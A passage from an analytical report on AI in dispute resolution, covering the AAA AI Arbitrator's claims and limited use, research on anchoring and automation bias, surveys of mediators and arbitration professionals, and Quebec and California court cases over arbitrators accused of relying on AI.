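The forecasts in days and percentages don't match. If the software made a 60- to 75-day case 20 to 25 percent faster, the case would take 45 to 60 days, but getting it down to 30 to 45 days would require a cut of 40 to 50 percent. The two forecasts may use different starting points, but a company deciding whether to opt in can't tell which one applies to its case. *International Arbitration*, from the law firm Akin, treats the 30 to 45 days as a projection.

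None of these figures can have come from a series of real awards, at least until the spring of 2026. Quinn Emanuel reported that the AI Arbitrator had not issued its first award as of March, partly because both parties have to agree to use it. The Association's web page now attributes its savings to "early results", but it repeats the figures from the fact sheet, 20 to 25 percent faster and at least 35 percent cheaper, which the Association published before the tool had handled any cases.

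An empty record after four months doesn't prove that the tool is bad. Contracts signed before 2025 don't mention it, so in most early disputes both sides would have had to agree to use it after the dispute had begun. The contractor who owes $48,000 has little reason to want a faster procedure. Clauses that name the AI Arbitrator in advance would solve this, but disputes under new contracts take months or years to arise. Quinn Emanuel also wonders whether some companies will instead require a human arbitrator in their contracts.

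By December 2026 the Association had opened the tool to commercial cases, but still only to two-party disputes decided on documents alone. It expects to add higher-value and more complex disputes, and eventually consumer and employment cases, according to Bloomberg Government. Its web page lists seventeen arbitrators on the panel, and five industry prizes and a nomination for the product, but not how many cases the tool has handled or how many awards it has issued. The July release notes mention a fault that sends parties duplicate emails after a final award. The tool may have issued real awards by now, or testers may have found the fault.

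The expansion therefore went ahead without any public evidence from live construction cases. The Association may have private evidence, and according to Didia's slides, it can slow or pause the expansion. Expanding to consumer cases would be a bigger step, because buyers often consent through standard terms they haven't read, whereas two construction companies that both tick a box have made a real choice.

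### Who decides when a person signs a draft

The American Arbitration Association's *Introducing the AAA® AI Arbitrator* describes the software as help with structure and analysis, while the human arbitrator judges the case and answers for the result. The Association holds that the award belongs to the human arbitrator, who is responsible for finding and correcting any mistake. The law firm Troutman Pepper Locke agrees, calling the tool "less a radical departure than a pragmatic iteration" in *The AI Arbitrator*.

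Supporters can also point to courts, where judges have long signed opinions that their clerks drafted. But a judge usually tells the clerk which side won before the clerk starts writing, while the AI Arbitrator's draft already proposes a winner and an amount. The human arbitrator does comment on the issues before the software writes the draft, which makes the process closer to working with a clerk. By then, however, the software has already chosen the issues and proposed an answer to each.

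*The AI Arbitrator*, a supporter's essay on the American Arbitration Association's website, answers lawyers who think AI will never resolve disputes by pointing to how quickly the systems are improving. They are improving quickly, but this defence of the tool weakens the Association's case, because the signature matters less as a safeguard if the software's answer is good enough to rely on. The signature is most useful when the draft is sometimes wrong and the reader can see where.

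KJK's *AAA-ICDR Introduces AI Arbitrator* (2026) warns of undue reliance on the software's analysis. Sinnott, writing for the law firm Gowling WLG, asks how much discretion the arbitrator has over the draft in practice. The arbitrator formally has full discretion and, according to Georgetown Law's *AI Arbitration*, may reject the analysis altogether. Practitioners whom Mealey's (2026) questioned about the tool drew the line between actively editing the draft and passively endorsing it.

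Outsiders cannot easily tell whether an arbitrator actively edited an AI draft or passively accepted it, because the arbitrator signs the award either way. After a Canadian court set aside an award for overreliance on AI, Law360's *AI Use In Arbitration Faces Red-Line Questions* asked how anyone would detect such overreliance without an obvious error such as an invented case. It could be easier to detect with the AI Arbitrator than with most arbitrators' private use of ChatGPT, because the platform can record what the human changed.

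### How people review a machine's answer

Anchoring is the tendency to stay close to the first number one sees, even when it carries no information. Guthrie, Rachlinski and Wistrich (2001) tested it on 167 American federal magistrate judges in *Inside the Judicial Mind*. The judges read about a badly injured plaintiff and decided what the claim was worth. Some first had to rule on a plainly hopeless request to dismiss the case because it was worth less than $75,000. Those judges awarded $882,000 on average, and the others $1,249,000. Almost all of them had rejected the request, but the $75,000 figure still seems to have lowered their average award by 29 percent.

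A draft award should have a stronger influence than that, since it comes with reasons and is usually close to right. The evidence on AI advice is mixed, though. In *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (Rosbach et al., 2024), 28 pathology experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue images, first alone and then with an AI estimate. Their estimates improved overall, but in 7 percent of cases they dropped a correct answer because the AI had given a wrong one. Time pressure didn't make this more frequent, though it seemed to make the resulting errors larger.

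Estimating a percentage from an image is similar to deciding how much of a $9,000 repair bill is reasonable. The experts had also formed their own opinions first, which should have protected them. An arbitrator who starts with the software's summary has no earlier opinion to compare it with.

*Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (2023), by Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, reports contrary evidence from three experiments in the Netherlands, the last of them with civil servants. People followed an algorithm's prediction no more than the same prediction from a human expert. If that holds for arbitrators, the AI Arbitrator's draft is no more dangerous than a human assistant's, though people can rely too heavily on either.

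*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments. People working with AI did better than people alone, but on average they did worse than the better of the two alone. The combination did worst by that comparison when the task was to choose between options, and better when it was to create something. Drafting an award involves both, so an arbitrator using software might write a clearer award than either would alone but still pick the wrong winner more often than the better of the two. On average, the combination also outperformed both when the human was better than the AI, but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. If that carries over to arbitration, an arbitrator's review will add less as the software's drafts improve.

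Reviewing software drafts can produce fewer wrong awards than an arbitrator working alone, even if the reviewer misses many mistakes. Suppose an arbitrator working alone gets 8 awards in 100 wrong, and the software's drafts are wrong in 10. If the reviewer corrects half of those and spoils none of the good ones, 5 wrong awards remain. If the drafts are wrong in 20 cases, 10 remain, and the parties would have been better off without the software. Whether anchoring matters depends on these rates, none of which are public so far.

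Even in the better case, the 5 wrong awards might all favour the same side if they come from the software misreading the same clause.

The law firm Travers Smith says parties would want to know whether human arbitrators confirm or overturn the software's decisions. The Association should be able to tell them, since Didia's slides list human edits among the things the Association reviews. If arbitrators accepted 95 percent of drafts, that could mean the drafts are good or that the arbitrators have stopped checking them. Giving a sample of files to a second arbitrator who never sees the draft would show which.

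Surveys of trust can't establish whether AI tools deserve it. The American Arbitration Association's *Trust in Legal AI Grows with Experience* (2026) reports that arbitration professionals who regularly use AI trust it significantly more than those who don't. Regular users may have learned that the tools are reliable, or they may have become less watchful. People who distrust AI are also less likely to become regular users.

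One useful safeguard against passive review is that the platform requires arbitrators to give feedback on the key issues before they reach the amounts. Until the July 2026 update, a fault let them skip this step. Another fault let the software use its analysis of the issues to determine the award before that analysis was complete. It is unclear whether either happened in a real case, but the first shows how much keeping a "human in the loop" depends on software that stops arbitrators from moving on until they have reviewed the issues.

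Cutting costs and handling more cases will both put pressure on the time an arbitrator spends on each case. Suppose a documents-only case costs $6,000, of which $4,500 pays for fifteen hours of an arbitrator's work at $300 an hour. A 35 percent saving is $2,100, and if all of it comes from the arbitrator's hours, eight hours remain. That is probably enough to read the file of a drywall dispute properly. In *Modernizing a 100-year-old business model with AI*, McKinsey, which helped build the system, gives a more ambitious goal of a tenfold increase in the number of cases the Association can handle. Some of that increase could come from recruiting more arbitrators. If the current panel handled all the cases in the same working hours, each arbitrator would have an hour and a half per case.

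## What disputants and professionals say about AI in disputes

The AI Arbitrator handles a case only if both sides agree to use it, and an AI mediator's proposal is not binding unless both sides accept it. The spread of these tools therefore depends partly on what people think of them. Researchers have mostly asked lawyers, arbitrators and mediators for their views, because they are much easier to find than people who have made a single complaint.

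### A thousand people in South Korea

The most direct evidence about the public comes from *Mediating under the Shadow of AI* (Park, 2026), a web experiment with 1,000 people in South Korea. It studied court-annexed mediation, which a court offers as part of a lawsuit. Park tested AI in what the paper calls a procedural role, where a chatbot acts as the mediator, and a substantive role, where AI writes the settlement proposal.

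Participants distrusted AI mediation at first, but notably less after going through the process and reading the proposal. They also rated AI-written plans as significantly fairer and more accurate than human-written ones. People were responding to the AI or human label if both kinds of plan had the same text, but if the texts differed, the AI may have written better plans. Evaluators similarly preferred GPT-4o's wording in Tan and colleagues' tests.

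The higher ratings don't seem to have changed many decisions. According to an earlier summary of the study, *Mediating under the Shadow of AI* (2025), neither the chatbot nor the AI-written plan significantly affected people's willingness to accept the plan or their satisfaction with the process. Yet Park's later summary says the ratings of fairness and accuracy "fully mediated" acceptance and satisfaction, meaning that AI authorship affected both only through those ratings.

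Both statements can be true. For example, if AI authorship raises the fairness rating by a fifth of a point, and each extra point makes people 10 percentage points more likely to accept, acceptance rises by 2 percentage points. Even an experiment with 500 people in each group can reliably detect only gaps of about 9 points or more, so it would show no clear overall effect. Neither summary gives effect sizes, so the drop in distrust could be large or modest.

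Park also varied how much the participants learned about the reasoning. A global explanation gives general rules, for example that the seller bears the loss when the packaging was poor. A local explanation applies them to the case, for example by noting that this seller used one layer of paper. Global explanations increased acceptance only when a chatbot ran the mediation. Local explanations backfired when a person had written the proposal. Perhaps a specific reason is easier to dispute, though that should have hurt the AI's proposals too.

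Research at University College Dublin found a similar benefit in court cases. Explaining how the AI reaches decisions can significantly increase trust in AI-assisted rulings and make people less inclined to appeal when they lose, according to ResponseSource's *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions*. But fewer appeals are welcome only if the rulings are right, and a general explanation of how the AI works may reassure the losing side without helping them notice that it misread their contract.

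Park's participants had no lawsuit of their own, so they could accept a plan without paying anyone or refuse it without facing a trial.

### What mediators want help with

Garcia Ayala, Wee and colleagues interviewed 21 professional mediators for about an hour each for *MedAIting with the Mediators* (2026). Sixteen worked in the United States and five in the United Arab Emirates. They had an average of 13.6 years of experience and handled workplace, family, business and small-claims disputes.

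| Help they wanted from AI | Mediators, out of 21 |
|---|---|
| Assistance during the session that doesn't take it over | 16 |
| Reality testing, such as whether a party's expectations are realistic | 16 |
| Live notes and suggested questions | 10 |
| Drafting the agreement | 8 |
| Live charts of the parties' positions | 6 |
| A first draft of the agenda | 4 |

These counts come from open-ended conversations, so a mediator who never mentioned agendas may still want help with them. The paperwork requests are the easiest to understand, since one divorce agreement can take seven hours to draft. It has to cover, for example, what happens if a couple who still own a house together disagree years later about selling it. One mediator wanted software to leave voicemails and collect consent forms, but thought people find robots on the phone annoying.

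The objections were mostly about authority. A mediator whom the researchers call Owen accepted that AI might suggest options, as long as only the parties decide. Lina recalled a mediation in which AI suggested a settlement figure, the parties anchored on it, and the talks stalled. This is only one recollection, but forecasting tools are meant to help parties settle, and here the figure did the opposite.

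Lina also thought AI could replace judges more easily than mediators, because a judge sifts evidence while a mediator builds trust.

Sophie, a divorce mediator, went furthest in the other direction. Sophie feels unable to tell clients that they are overestimating their chances, but thinks AI could give them a probability. Sophie also imagines a future in which mediators read transcripts of AI-led sessions and step in only when something goes wrong. Using software to convey what a neutral may not say is a problem because the mediator has still chosen to show the client the number, and if it is wrong, the client may have no one to blame.

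Garcia Ayala and colleagues then used the interviews to sketch three AI agents and looked for ways the agents could fail. One would chart each side's position, but an obstructive lawyer could distort the chart with an absurd demand. Another would screen couples for domestic violence. It might stop a mediation that a victim had chosen as the quickest way out of the marriage, or mistake a calm abuser for the reasonable one.

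The third agent would alert mediators who strayed from an agreed plan, and the researchers' argument against it is less convincing. In their example, a junior mediator chatted in Spanish slang with one of two groups of students and scolded them, after which the other group withdrew. The researchers fault the agent for flagging the slang, which they call necessary for building rapport. But the senior mediator thought the junior's behaviour had damaged the session, so an alert might have helped.

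They conclude that agents would rearrange mediators' work more than reduce it, since someone has to supervise, explain and sometimes overrule the agents. Nobody has built the three agents, so this is a prediction. Whatever the design, they seem right that a company that charges per agreement has a reason to build an agent that closes cases quickly, while one that relies on mediators' satisfaction scores has a reason to please mediators, and neither incentive depends on the disputants' satisfaction.

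### What arbitration professionals accept

The largest survey comes from Queen Mary University of London, whose arbitration school has run it for about two decades. The law firm White & Case funded the latest edition and published the results (White & Case, 2025). Between October and December 2024, 2,402 people completed an online questionnaire, and the researchers also interviewed 117 people. It was still the latest edition in July 2026, when Queen Mary professor Loukas Mistelis presented it at a conference (SCC Online, *Asia is becoming a superpower of disputes*, 2026).

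In the five years before the survey, 64 percent of respondents had used AI for factual or legal research at least sometimes, and 28 percent had used it to draft submissions. Over the next five years, 91 percent expected to use it for research and 66 percent to draft submissions.

The researchers also asked whether it is "appropriate for arbitrators to use AI to assist" with five tasks. They told respondents to assume that the tribunal would oversee the process and review the output.

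| Task | Appropriate |
|---|---|
| Calculating damages and costs | 77% |
| Summarising submissions or evidence | 66% |
| Drafting procedural parts of awards and orders | 60% |
| Assessing the merits or accuracy of submissions or evidence | 31% |
| Drafting the reasoning of awards and decisions | 23% |

The last two rows show that most respondents objected to AI-drafted reasoning even when told to assume human review. Supporters of the AI Arbitrator rely on a human arbitrator's review to make it legitimate. The AI Arbitrator summarises the case, which two-thirds would accept, and then analyses the issues and drafts the award, which most would not. One interviewee doubted even the summaries, because "summarising the facts is part of the cognitive process of decision-making".

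Approval also depended on who was answering. Calculating damages was the most popular use because many respondents saw it as arithmetic, but every damages expert the researchers interviewed had serious reservations because they couldn't check the method or assumptions behind the figure. People seem more willing to give software the work they know less well, and Lina's view that judging is easier to automate than mediating fits this pattern.

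Respondents also applied different standards to arbitrators and to themselves. Sixty-nine percent expected to use AI to evaluate legal arguments within five years, but only 31 percent thought arbitrators should use it to assess the merits. These positions are compatible because a lawyer can ignore bad advice from software before the hearing, while the parties are bound by an arbitrator's mistaken decision.

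When asked what holds AI back, 51 percent of respondents chose undetected errors and bias, and 47 percent chose breaches of confidentiality. Respondents could choose up to three answers. The people who pay for arbitration may have the same worries. Baker McKenzie's *The Future of International Arbitration* (2026) surveyed 600 senior legal and risk professionals in six large economies, and their leading concern was technology and data security. Rising costs and delays came second, and the law firm notes that reducing them probably requires more technology.

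The Queen Mary sample suits the survey's purpose of studying international commercial arbitration. Two-thirds of the respondents were lawyers in private practice, arbitrators or both. A commentary, *The 2025 International Arbitration Survey* (2025), calls the 3 percent share of in-house counsel surprisingly low, but that figure covers only those working for governments. Companies' in-house lawyers made up another 7 percent. Anyone interested could take part, so people with strong views on AI may have been more likely to finish the survey.

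None of the respondents were consumers, and Mistelis would not expect any to be. In the July speech he called arbitration "a luxury market" that was never intended for low-value consumer claims. Someone who can afford three arbitrators reasonably wants them to write their own reasons, but a buyer with a cracked camera is choosing between a decision drafted by software and no decision. Nobody asked the respondents about that choice.

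The answers are also two years old. People filled in the questionnaire a year before the AI Arbitrator was introduced, and many of their complaints about AI's weak legal reasoning concerned models that later ones have far surpassed. Better models might change the minds of people worried about errors, but they wouldn't satisfy those who think that reasoning is the arbitrator's personal duty.

### Does using AI make people trust it?

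The American Arbitration Association's September 2026 survey, produced with help from the legal research company Jus Mundi, found that arbitration professionals who regularly used AI trusted it more than others in the field did. The title, *Trust in Legal AI Grows with Experience*, describes a change over time, but the finding compares two groups.

Higher trust among professionals who use AI can be mistaken for an effect of using it. Suppose 40 of 100 professionals trust AI from the start, and 30 of them take it up, as do 10 of the 60 who distrust it. Even if nobody changes their mind, a survey will find that 75 percent of users trust AI, compared with 17 percent of non-users.

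To test whether experience builds trust, researchers need to ask the same people before and after. Park did this, and distrust fell, which gives the title some support. But Park's participants spent one session with a mediation tool that, as far as they knew, worked. A lawyer who has used AI for a year may also have caught it inventing a case, so longer experience might not reduce distrust in the same way.

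Both sponsors have a commercial interest in lawyers using AI. The Association runs the AI Arbitrator, and when it announced in March 2026 that the product had won a Legalweek prize, it described the tool as "fast, cost-effective, and trusted". Jus Mundi joined the Hong Kong International Arbitration Centre in 2025 in a project that uses AI tools (Faegre Drinker, 2026). This doesn't make the finding false, but it is very useful to a company that wants hesitant lawyers to try AI.

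Morae's *Only 33% of Legal Professionals Trust the Results of AI-Assisted Legal Work* (2026) draws on a survey of 850 senior legal professionals and attributes the low trust to flawed implementation rather than the technology. Morae sells technology services to legal departments, and its survey covered legal work in general, most of which doesn't involve deciding disputes.

Figures for use also vary widely. Daily Journal's *Reports of my depth are greatly exaggerated* describes a separate survey of arbitrators in which 13 percent used AI tools and 25 percent of all respondents were at least conditionally open to them. It also cites an American Bar Association survey of more than 2,800 people in which 31 percent of lawyers used generative AI in 2025. Queen Mary's 64 percent is far higher, probably in part because its researchers asked about any use over five years and about "AI tools and technology",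 which may include search software that predates ChatGPT. They also surveyed a different mix of people.

### Stated views and actual choices

Members of the public seem to distrust AI less in practice than they say they do. Park's participants began sceptical but were about as willing to accept a plan when AI had a part in it as when it did not. In Yang and Nyarko's experiment, both sides accepted the AI's revised deal in 87 percent of pairs. That experiment had no human-written proposals for comparison, so it does not show that people prefer AI proposals.

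Simson (2026), in *Excitement, Tinged With Skepticism, Over AAA's AI Arbitrator*, found that lawyers were excited about the American Arbitration Association's AI arbitrator, but many were reluctant to be the first to use it. The law firm Quinn Emanuel reported that the tool had not yet issued an award.

The difference may have little to do with attitudes to AI. The negotiators read a finished proposal and were free to refuse it, whereas a company that chooses a binding award commits itself before seeing any of the reasoning. Its lawyer also takes a professional risk, since a client who would usually blame an experienced arbitrator for a loss may instead blame the lawyer who recommended new software.

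Low uptake is consistent with the Queen Mary respondents' objection to AI-drafted reasoning but doesn't strongly confirm it, since older contracts couldn't have named the tool. Clearer evidence would come from companies that turn down the option when their contract includes it, and from their reasons for doing so.

The International Chamber of Commerce, which runs one of the main arbitration institutions, has set up a task force on AI and launched a survey in July on how people use AI in arbitration and ADR, according to CMS's *AI in Arbitration* (2026). Like earlier surveys, it will rely on respondents' accounts of their own behaviour, and some may hesitate to admit that software wrote part of an award. Field experiments avoid this problem. *Using AI in Small-loan Mediation* (2024), registered in December by researchers at the University of Hong Kong and Fudan University, describes one in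 which the parties have their own money at stake.

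## Court rulings on arbitrators accused of relying on AI

In two cases, one in Quebec and one in California, the losing party asked a court to cancel an arbitration award, partly on the grounds that the arbitrator had delegated the work to AI. The Quebec court cancelled the award, while the California court dismissed the case without ruling on the AI allegation.

### A claim that came three years late

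The Quebec Superior Court's *Association des ressources intermédiaires d'hébergement du Québec (ARIHQ) c. Santé Québec* (2026) concerns Osman, a care home for adults in Montreal. Osman wanted about C$1,225,000 from the public health authority for available places that the authority did not fill from August 2019 to July 2022. The contract required written notice of any disagreement within 90 days. The authority gave its final refusal on November 3, 2021, but ARIHQ, the association that represents such homes, did not send the notice until August 1, 2024.

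The two sides chose an arbitrator from a list of ten names. After a half-day hearing, he dismissed the claim on August 8, 2025, because the notice was late, so he never considered whether the authority owed the money. In early November, a few days before the three-month limit ran out, Osman and the association asked the court to set the award aside.

The arbitrator's analysis rested on one article and four decisions. Nobody could find the article. Three of the decisions were supposedly court rulings, but their reference numbers led to unrelated cases. Quebec's legal information service confirmed that the fourth, an arbitration award, did not exist either. A real decision with a similar number concerned a deadline set by the Labour Code, not by a contract. The arbitrator cited other sources only when summarising the two sides' arguments.

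### Why one ground failed and the other succeeded

Osman and the association first argued that the award was contrary to public policy. Quebec's Civil Code forbids contracts from changing the time limit for suing, which is three years for a breach of contract, and they said the 90-day rule did that. Judge Martin Sheehan rejected the argument. An arbitrator may misread a statute, even one that parties can't contract out of, and the award will stand unless its result conflicts with fundamental principles. The 90-day rule also required a notice before any right to sue arose, so it was not a time limit for suing. Quebec's Court of Appeal had already upheld a similar 120-day rule in a construction contract.

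The other ground lets a court set aside an award if the arbitration did not follow the applicable procedure. The health authority pointed out that the law does not list AI use as a reason to set aside an award. Sheehan agreed, but held that the procedural ground covers any serious breach that calls the integrity of the arbitration into question. A court must then weigh how serious the breach was and how far it affected the award.

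Sheehan considered writing the reasons part of the procedure, because the parties chose this arbitrator and can expect the decision to be his. Sheehan also quoted an earlier ruling's observation that judges often discover a first impression was wrong only when they try to justify it in writing. Arbitrators must also keep their deliberations secret, so that the award reflects only their own opinion. They may use researchers, clerks and translators, provided they remain responsible for the drafting.

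The health authority argued that, without an expert witness, the court could not find that the arbitrator had used AI. Sheehan answered that a fact in a civil case need only be more likely true than not, and that the false reference numbers were sufficient evidence. Since every source behind the reasoning was invented, he concluded that the arbitrator had delegated his authority and failed to review the result. He set the award aside and gave the parties 60 days to choose a new arbitrator. Osman can therefore reargue the deadline issue, though it may still lose.

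The judgment is less convincing on whether the false sources changed the outcome. Sheehan reasoned that the arbitrator might have reconsidered if he had checked them, and concluded that the breach had probably affected the result. But the real Court of Appeal ruling on the 120-day rule tends to support the arbitrator's conclusion. Real research would have changed his reasoning, because he had treated the 90 days as a "forfeiture" rule, which extinguishes a right, and Sheehan noted that only a statute can create such a rule. If he had looked this up, he might have reached the same result with better reasoning, or a different result, as another arbitrator reportedly did on the same question.

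A court asked to set aside an arbitration award may not examine the merits. This rule normally protects awards from judges, but in this case it prevented the court from upholding the award on the ground that the decision was right anyway, as an appeal court could have done.

### What the arbitrator says happened

The judgment records no explanation from the arbitrator, but he later gave one to the trade publication Global Arbitration Review. According to Mayer Brown's *Canadian Court Annuls Arbitral Award for Delegation to AI* (2026), he said he wrote the award himself, based on his own view of the facts and the contract. He said he then asked a legal AI tool to add supporting authorities and did not check them because he trusted the service.

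If his explanation is accurate, no software decided the case. The award might still have been struck down, since he had signed paragraphs describing rulings he had never read. But the court's word "delegated" covers two different failures, adding unread citations to a finished decision and letting ChatGPT pick the winner.

Sheehan said that a wrong reference, or the use of AI as a drafting tool, will not always cancel an award. Courts might excuse minimal use of AI, or its use on a less important issue. The law firm Gowling WLG sets the limit where something other than the arbitrator takes over the reasoning and writing. The table applies that limit to four imaginary arbitrators.

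| What the arbitrator did | False citations | Likely result under the Quebec test |
|---|---|---|
| Wrote the award and had AI improve the wording | None | Award stands |
| Wrote the award and had AI add one case to three real ones | One | Award probably stands |
| Wrote the award and had AI supply every authority | All | Set aside |
| Had AI choose the winner and write the reasons, then checked the citations | None | Should be set aside, but the loser may never find out |

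The last arbitrator delegated the most work to AI but left the least evidence of it. As legal AI tools get better at citing real cases, proof like the fake citations Osman found will become rarer, even if arbitrators delegate more. In Law360, Duane Morris lawyer Jeffrey Hamera calls the Quebec case "kind of an anomaly" because the arbitrator did not follow the current practice of checking citations.

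Other evidence could show whether the arbitrator or the AI made the decision. Sheehan discussed two Federal Court rulings on Chinook, a spreadsheet-based program that Canadian immigration officers use to view applications. Applicants had complained that the software decided their cases. They lost because the evidence showed that an officer had made each decision. Similar evidence about an arbitrator might include drafts, notes, or a tool's record of what the arbitrator typed and when. But a losing party may struggle to obtain any of it because arbitrators have to keep their deliberations secret, a duty that Sheehan cited as a reason against delegation.

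### An attempt to prove it without a false citation

John LaPaglia, an American who buys computer games, claimed $3,266.72 from Valve, which runs the online game store Steam. He argued that Valve had broken competition law and so charged him higher prices. The American Arbitration Association administered the case under a human arbitrator, before it launched its AI Arbitrator. The arbitrator heard the claim together with those of 22 other customers and rejected them all in January 2025. LaPaglia had no invented cases to cite as evidence that the arbitrator had relied on AI.

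In *Petition to Vacate Arbitration Award*, LaPaglia's lawyer, Morrow (2025), asked a federal court in California to cancel the award. Morrow argued that the arbitrator had joined the claims without LaPaglia's consent, refused to admit an expert report on Valve's market share, and "outsourced his adjudicative role" to AI.

The evidence that the arbitrator had relied on AI was circumstantial. The hearing had lasted ten days and produced a 2,000-page transcript. The last written argument arrived on December 23, and the arbitrator issued his 29-page award 15 days later, on the day he was due to leave for the Galapagos. During a break in the hearing, he had mentioned using ChatGPT to write an article about his aviation club. The award contained facts that nobody had presented, including a remark about horror elements on Roblox, a games platform popular with children. A law clerk asked ChatGPT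 whether a person or AI had written the Roblox paragraph, and ChatGPT answered that the awkward phrasing and repetition suggested AI.

ChatGPT's opinion on whether AI wrote an award is weak evidence, because a tired person rushing to catch a plane may also write awkwardly and repeat things. Suppose arbitrators use AI to draft 20 of every 100 awards, and ChatGPT flags 16 of those 20 but also 32 of the 80 that people wrote. Only 16 of the 48 flagged awards, or a third, would be AI drafts. Nobody in the case gave a figure for how often ChatGPT wrongly flags human writing.

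The unsourced facts are better evidence. The arbitrator wrote that Sony and Microsoft had formed a partnership on cloud gaming "just last year", although the companies announced it in 2019. He may have relied on an AI model, copied an old article, or misremembered. LaPaglia could object without proving which, because he had no chance to respond to a fact the arbitrator introduced on his own.

LaPaglia's petition quoted an 1853 Virginia ruling for the principle that arbitrators cannot delegate their authority. Valve replied that the ruling did not contain the quotation, and added that an arbitrator had recently sanctioned LaPaglia's arbitration lawyers over citations that AI had fabricated. *Iffy Claim* (2025), a post on the law professors' blog The Volokh Conspiracy, found that the words seem to come from an editor's note in an old printed volume.

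### Why the Californian court never answered

The US District Court for the Southern District of California dismissed *Lapaglia v. Valve Corporation* on December 9, 2025 because it had no jurisdiction. The Federal Arbitration Act, the 1925 law that governs most American arbitration, sets rules for how courts treat awards but does not by itself let a federal court hear a challenge to one. The case must also raise a question of federal law or be a dispute worth more than $75,000 between citizens of different states.

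LaPaglia's original claims involved federal competition law, but the US Supreme Court held in 2022 that judges must look only at the request to cancel the award, not at the underlying dispute. This request raised no federal question.

The amount in dispute also fell short of the more than $75,000 needed for federal diversity jurisdiction. The arbitrator had awarded LaPaglia nothing, and he had sought at most $9,800.16 in damages, three times his estimated loss. He argued that legal fees of at least $65,200 were reasonable, which would have brought the total to $75,000.16. The judge found that he had not properly shown those fees and that she could not have counted them even if he had. Valve told the court that a Washington state court had already confirmed the award in June.

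Most consumer claims are for far less than $75,000, so challenges to AI-assisted awards in these cases will usually have to go to state court.

### The American grounds for cancelling an award

Under the Federal Arbitration Act, a court may cancel ("vacate") an award if there was corruption, fraud, evident bias, or misconduct such as refusing to hear important evidence, or if the arbitrator exceeded the powers the parties granted. Federal courts in California also cancel awards that are "completely irrational" or show "manifest disregard of the law".

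David Horton, a law professor at the University of California, Davis, told Bloomberg Government that courts generally can't examine an arbitrator's reasoning, and doubted that a hallucinated citation alone "would be enough" to overturn an award. This is compatible with the Quebec ruling, since Sheehan also expected some awards with false references to stand. It is harder to predict what an American court would do with an award like Osman's, in which every authority was false. "Manifest disregard" is a poor fit because it normally requires that the arbitrator knew the law and ignored it, while this arbitrator apparently believed his cases were real.

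The losing party would have a better chance by arguing that the arbitrator exceeded his powers. LaPaglia's contract promised "a neutral arbitrator" and a written statement of reasons, and his lawyer argued that an award by AI meets neither requirement. She compared such an award to one that a federal appeals court cancelled in 2016 because an unqualified "imposter" had sat on the panel. The comparison works only if the software took part in deciding the case, which is hard to prove.

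An agreement to use AI would change the argument in both countries. The Quebec ground depends on whether the arbitrator followed the procedure the parties agreed on, and the American ground depends on the powers they granted the arbitrator. Two construction companies that chose the AI Arbitrator would have little basis to object that software drafted the award, but they could still object if the human arbitrator signed it unread, because they agreed to human review. Amy Schmitz, the law professor who described eBay's procedure, told Bloomberg Government that an award would be of doubtful validity under the Act if no human signed off on it.

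### Would other courts follow Quebec?

The Quebec ruling does not bind courts abroad, but the ground Sheehan applied closely mirrors one in the New York Convention on enforcing foreign awards. Wolters Kluwer's *ARIHQ v Santé Québec* makes this comparison and adds that most courts applying the Convention look for a substantial defect, or a link between the defect and the result. In *When the Arbitrator Uses ChatGPT & Co*, the German law firm Gleiss Lutz thinks the ruling could influence German courts.

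In England, according to Mayer Brown, the losing party would have to show a serious irregularity that caused substantial injustice, meaning the arbitrator might well have decided differently without it. Osman might have found that difficult, given the Court of Appeal's ruling on notice periods. But an English court could treat an invented authority as an unfair surprise, because the parties had no chance to challenge it. In 2019 the High Court set aside an award that relied on a finding nobody had put to the relevant witness.

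English law is stricter on a party that complains about a false case cited by its opponent. A party that could have discovered a problem with reasonable diligence and said nothing may lose the right to object later. Looking up a citation takes minutes, so a party that didn't check its opponent's cases during the arbitration may be unable to complain about them afterwards.

### How many awards are like Osman's?

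Wolters Kluwer describes the Quebec ruling as apparently the first in which a state court set aside an AI-drafted award, and Mayer Brown calls it the first publicly reported. The ruling is little guide to how often arbitrators misuse AI, because arbitration is confidential and an award usually becomes public only when somebody takes it to court. To challenge an award, the loser has to check the citations, pay for a lawyer and file within about three months. There could be a handful of similar awards or hundreds.

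The size of the claim also affects which awards reach a judge. Osman had C$1,225,000 at stake and an association to share the litigation, which ended in a two-day hearing. A buyer who lost $100 over a cracked camera would not pay a lawyer to look up the cases the arbitrator cited, and low fees give the arbitrator in such a dispute the most reason to rely on AI.

Arbitration institutions hold the awards, so they could look up every case cited in a year's awards without judging the reasoning or breaching confidentiality. This would show how often arbitrators cite cases that don't exist, but it would miss any arbitrator who let software decide the dispute and then checked the citations.

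## Who answers for the outcome: laws, professional rules and gaps

Suppose a €900 laptop fails five months after a customer bought it from a large online retailer. The retailer's complaints page refers the dispute to a mediation service, where an LLM reads both sides' messages and proposes a €200 refund. Both accept, and the customer ticks a box giving up any further claim. A repair costs €450. In the European Union, if a fault appears within the first year, the seller must usually fix it free of charge unless it can prove that the product was sound on delivery. The LLM never mentioned the right to a repair, and the customer is €250 worse off than if the retailer had fixed the laptop as the law required.

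### What the customer can demand

If the service assigned a human mediator, the mediator owed both sides neutrality and confidentiality. But mediators generally don't advise people on their legal rights, and passing on a poor but lawful suggestion would rarely be misconduct. If the LLM worked alone, the customer has no mediator to report.

The retailer can rely on the settlement, which is an ordinary contract. EU law stops sellers from taking away the right to a repair in advance, but a customer may give it up once the fault has appeared. To undo the settlement, the customer would normally have to show fraud, improper pressure or a serious mistake, and not knowing the law is rarely enough.

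The company that runs the service has a contract with the customer too, but its terms of use probably limit what it has to pay. The customer could argue that the company promised neutral help and didn't provide it. The best evidence would be the LLM's instructions and its proposals to other customers, which only the company has.

The developer of the LLM has no contract with the customer. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which covers products sold after December 9, 2026, treats software as a product, but it compensates people for injuries, damaged property and lost data, not for a bad settlement. In 2025 the European Commission withdrew a separate proposal that would have made it easier to prove fault in lawsuits over AI.

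In the United States, the customer would have even fewer people to sue after arbitration, because courts generally protect arbitrators and the institutions that administer cases from lawsuits over their decisions. It is unsettled whether this protection covers software that an institution supplies.

Few people would hire a lawyer over €250, so a rule helps this customer only if it protects them before the settlement or can be enforced afterwards without a lawsuit.

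### California's rule for arbitrators

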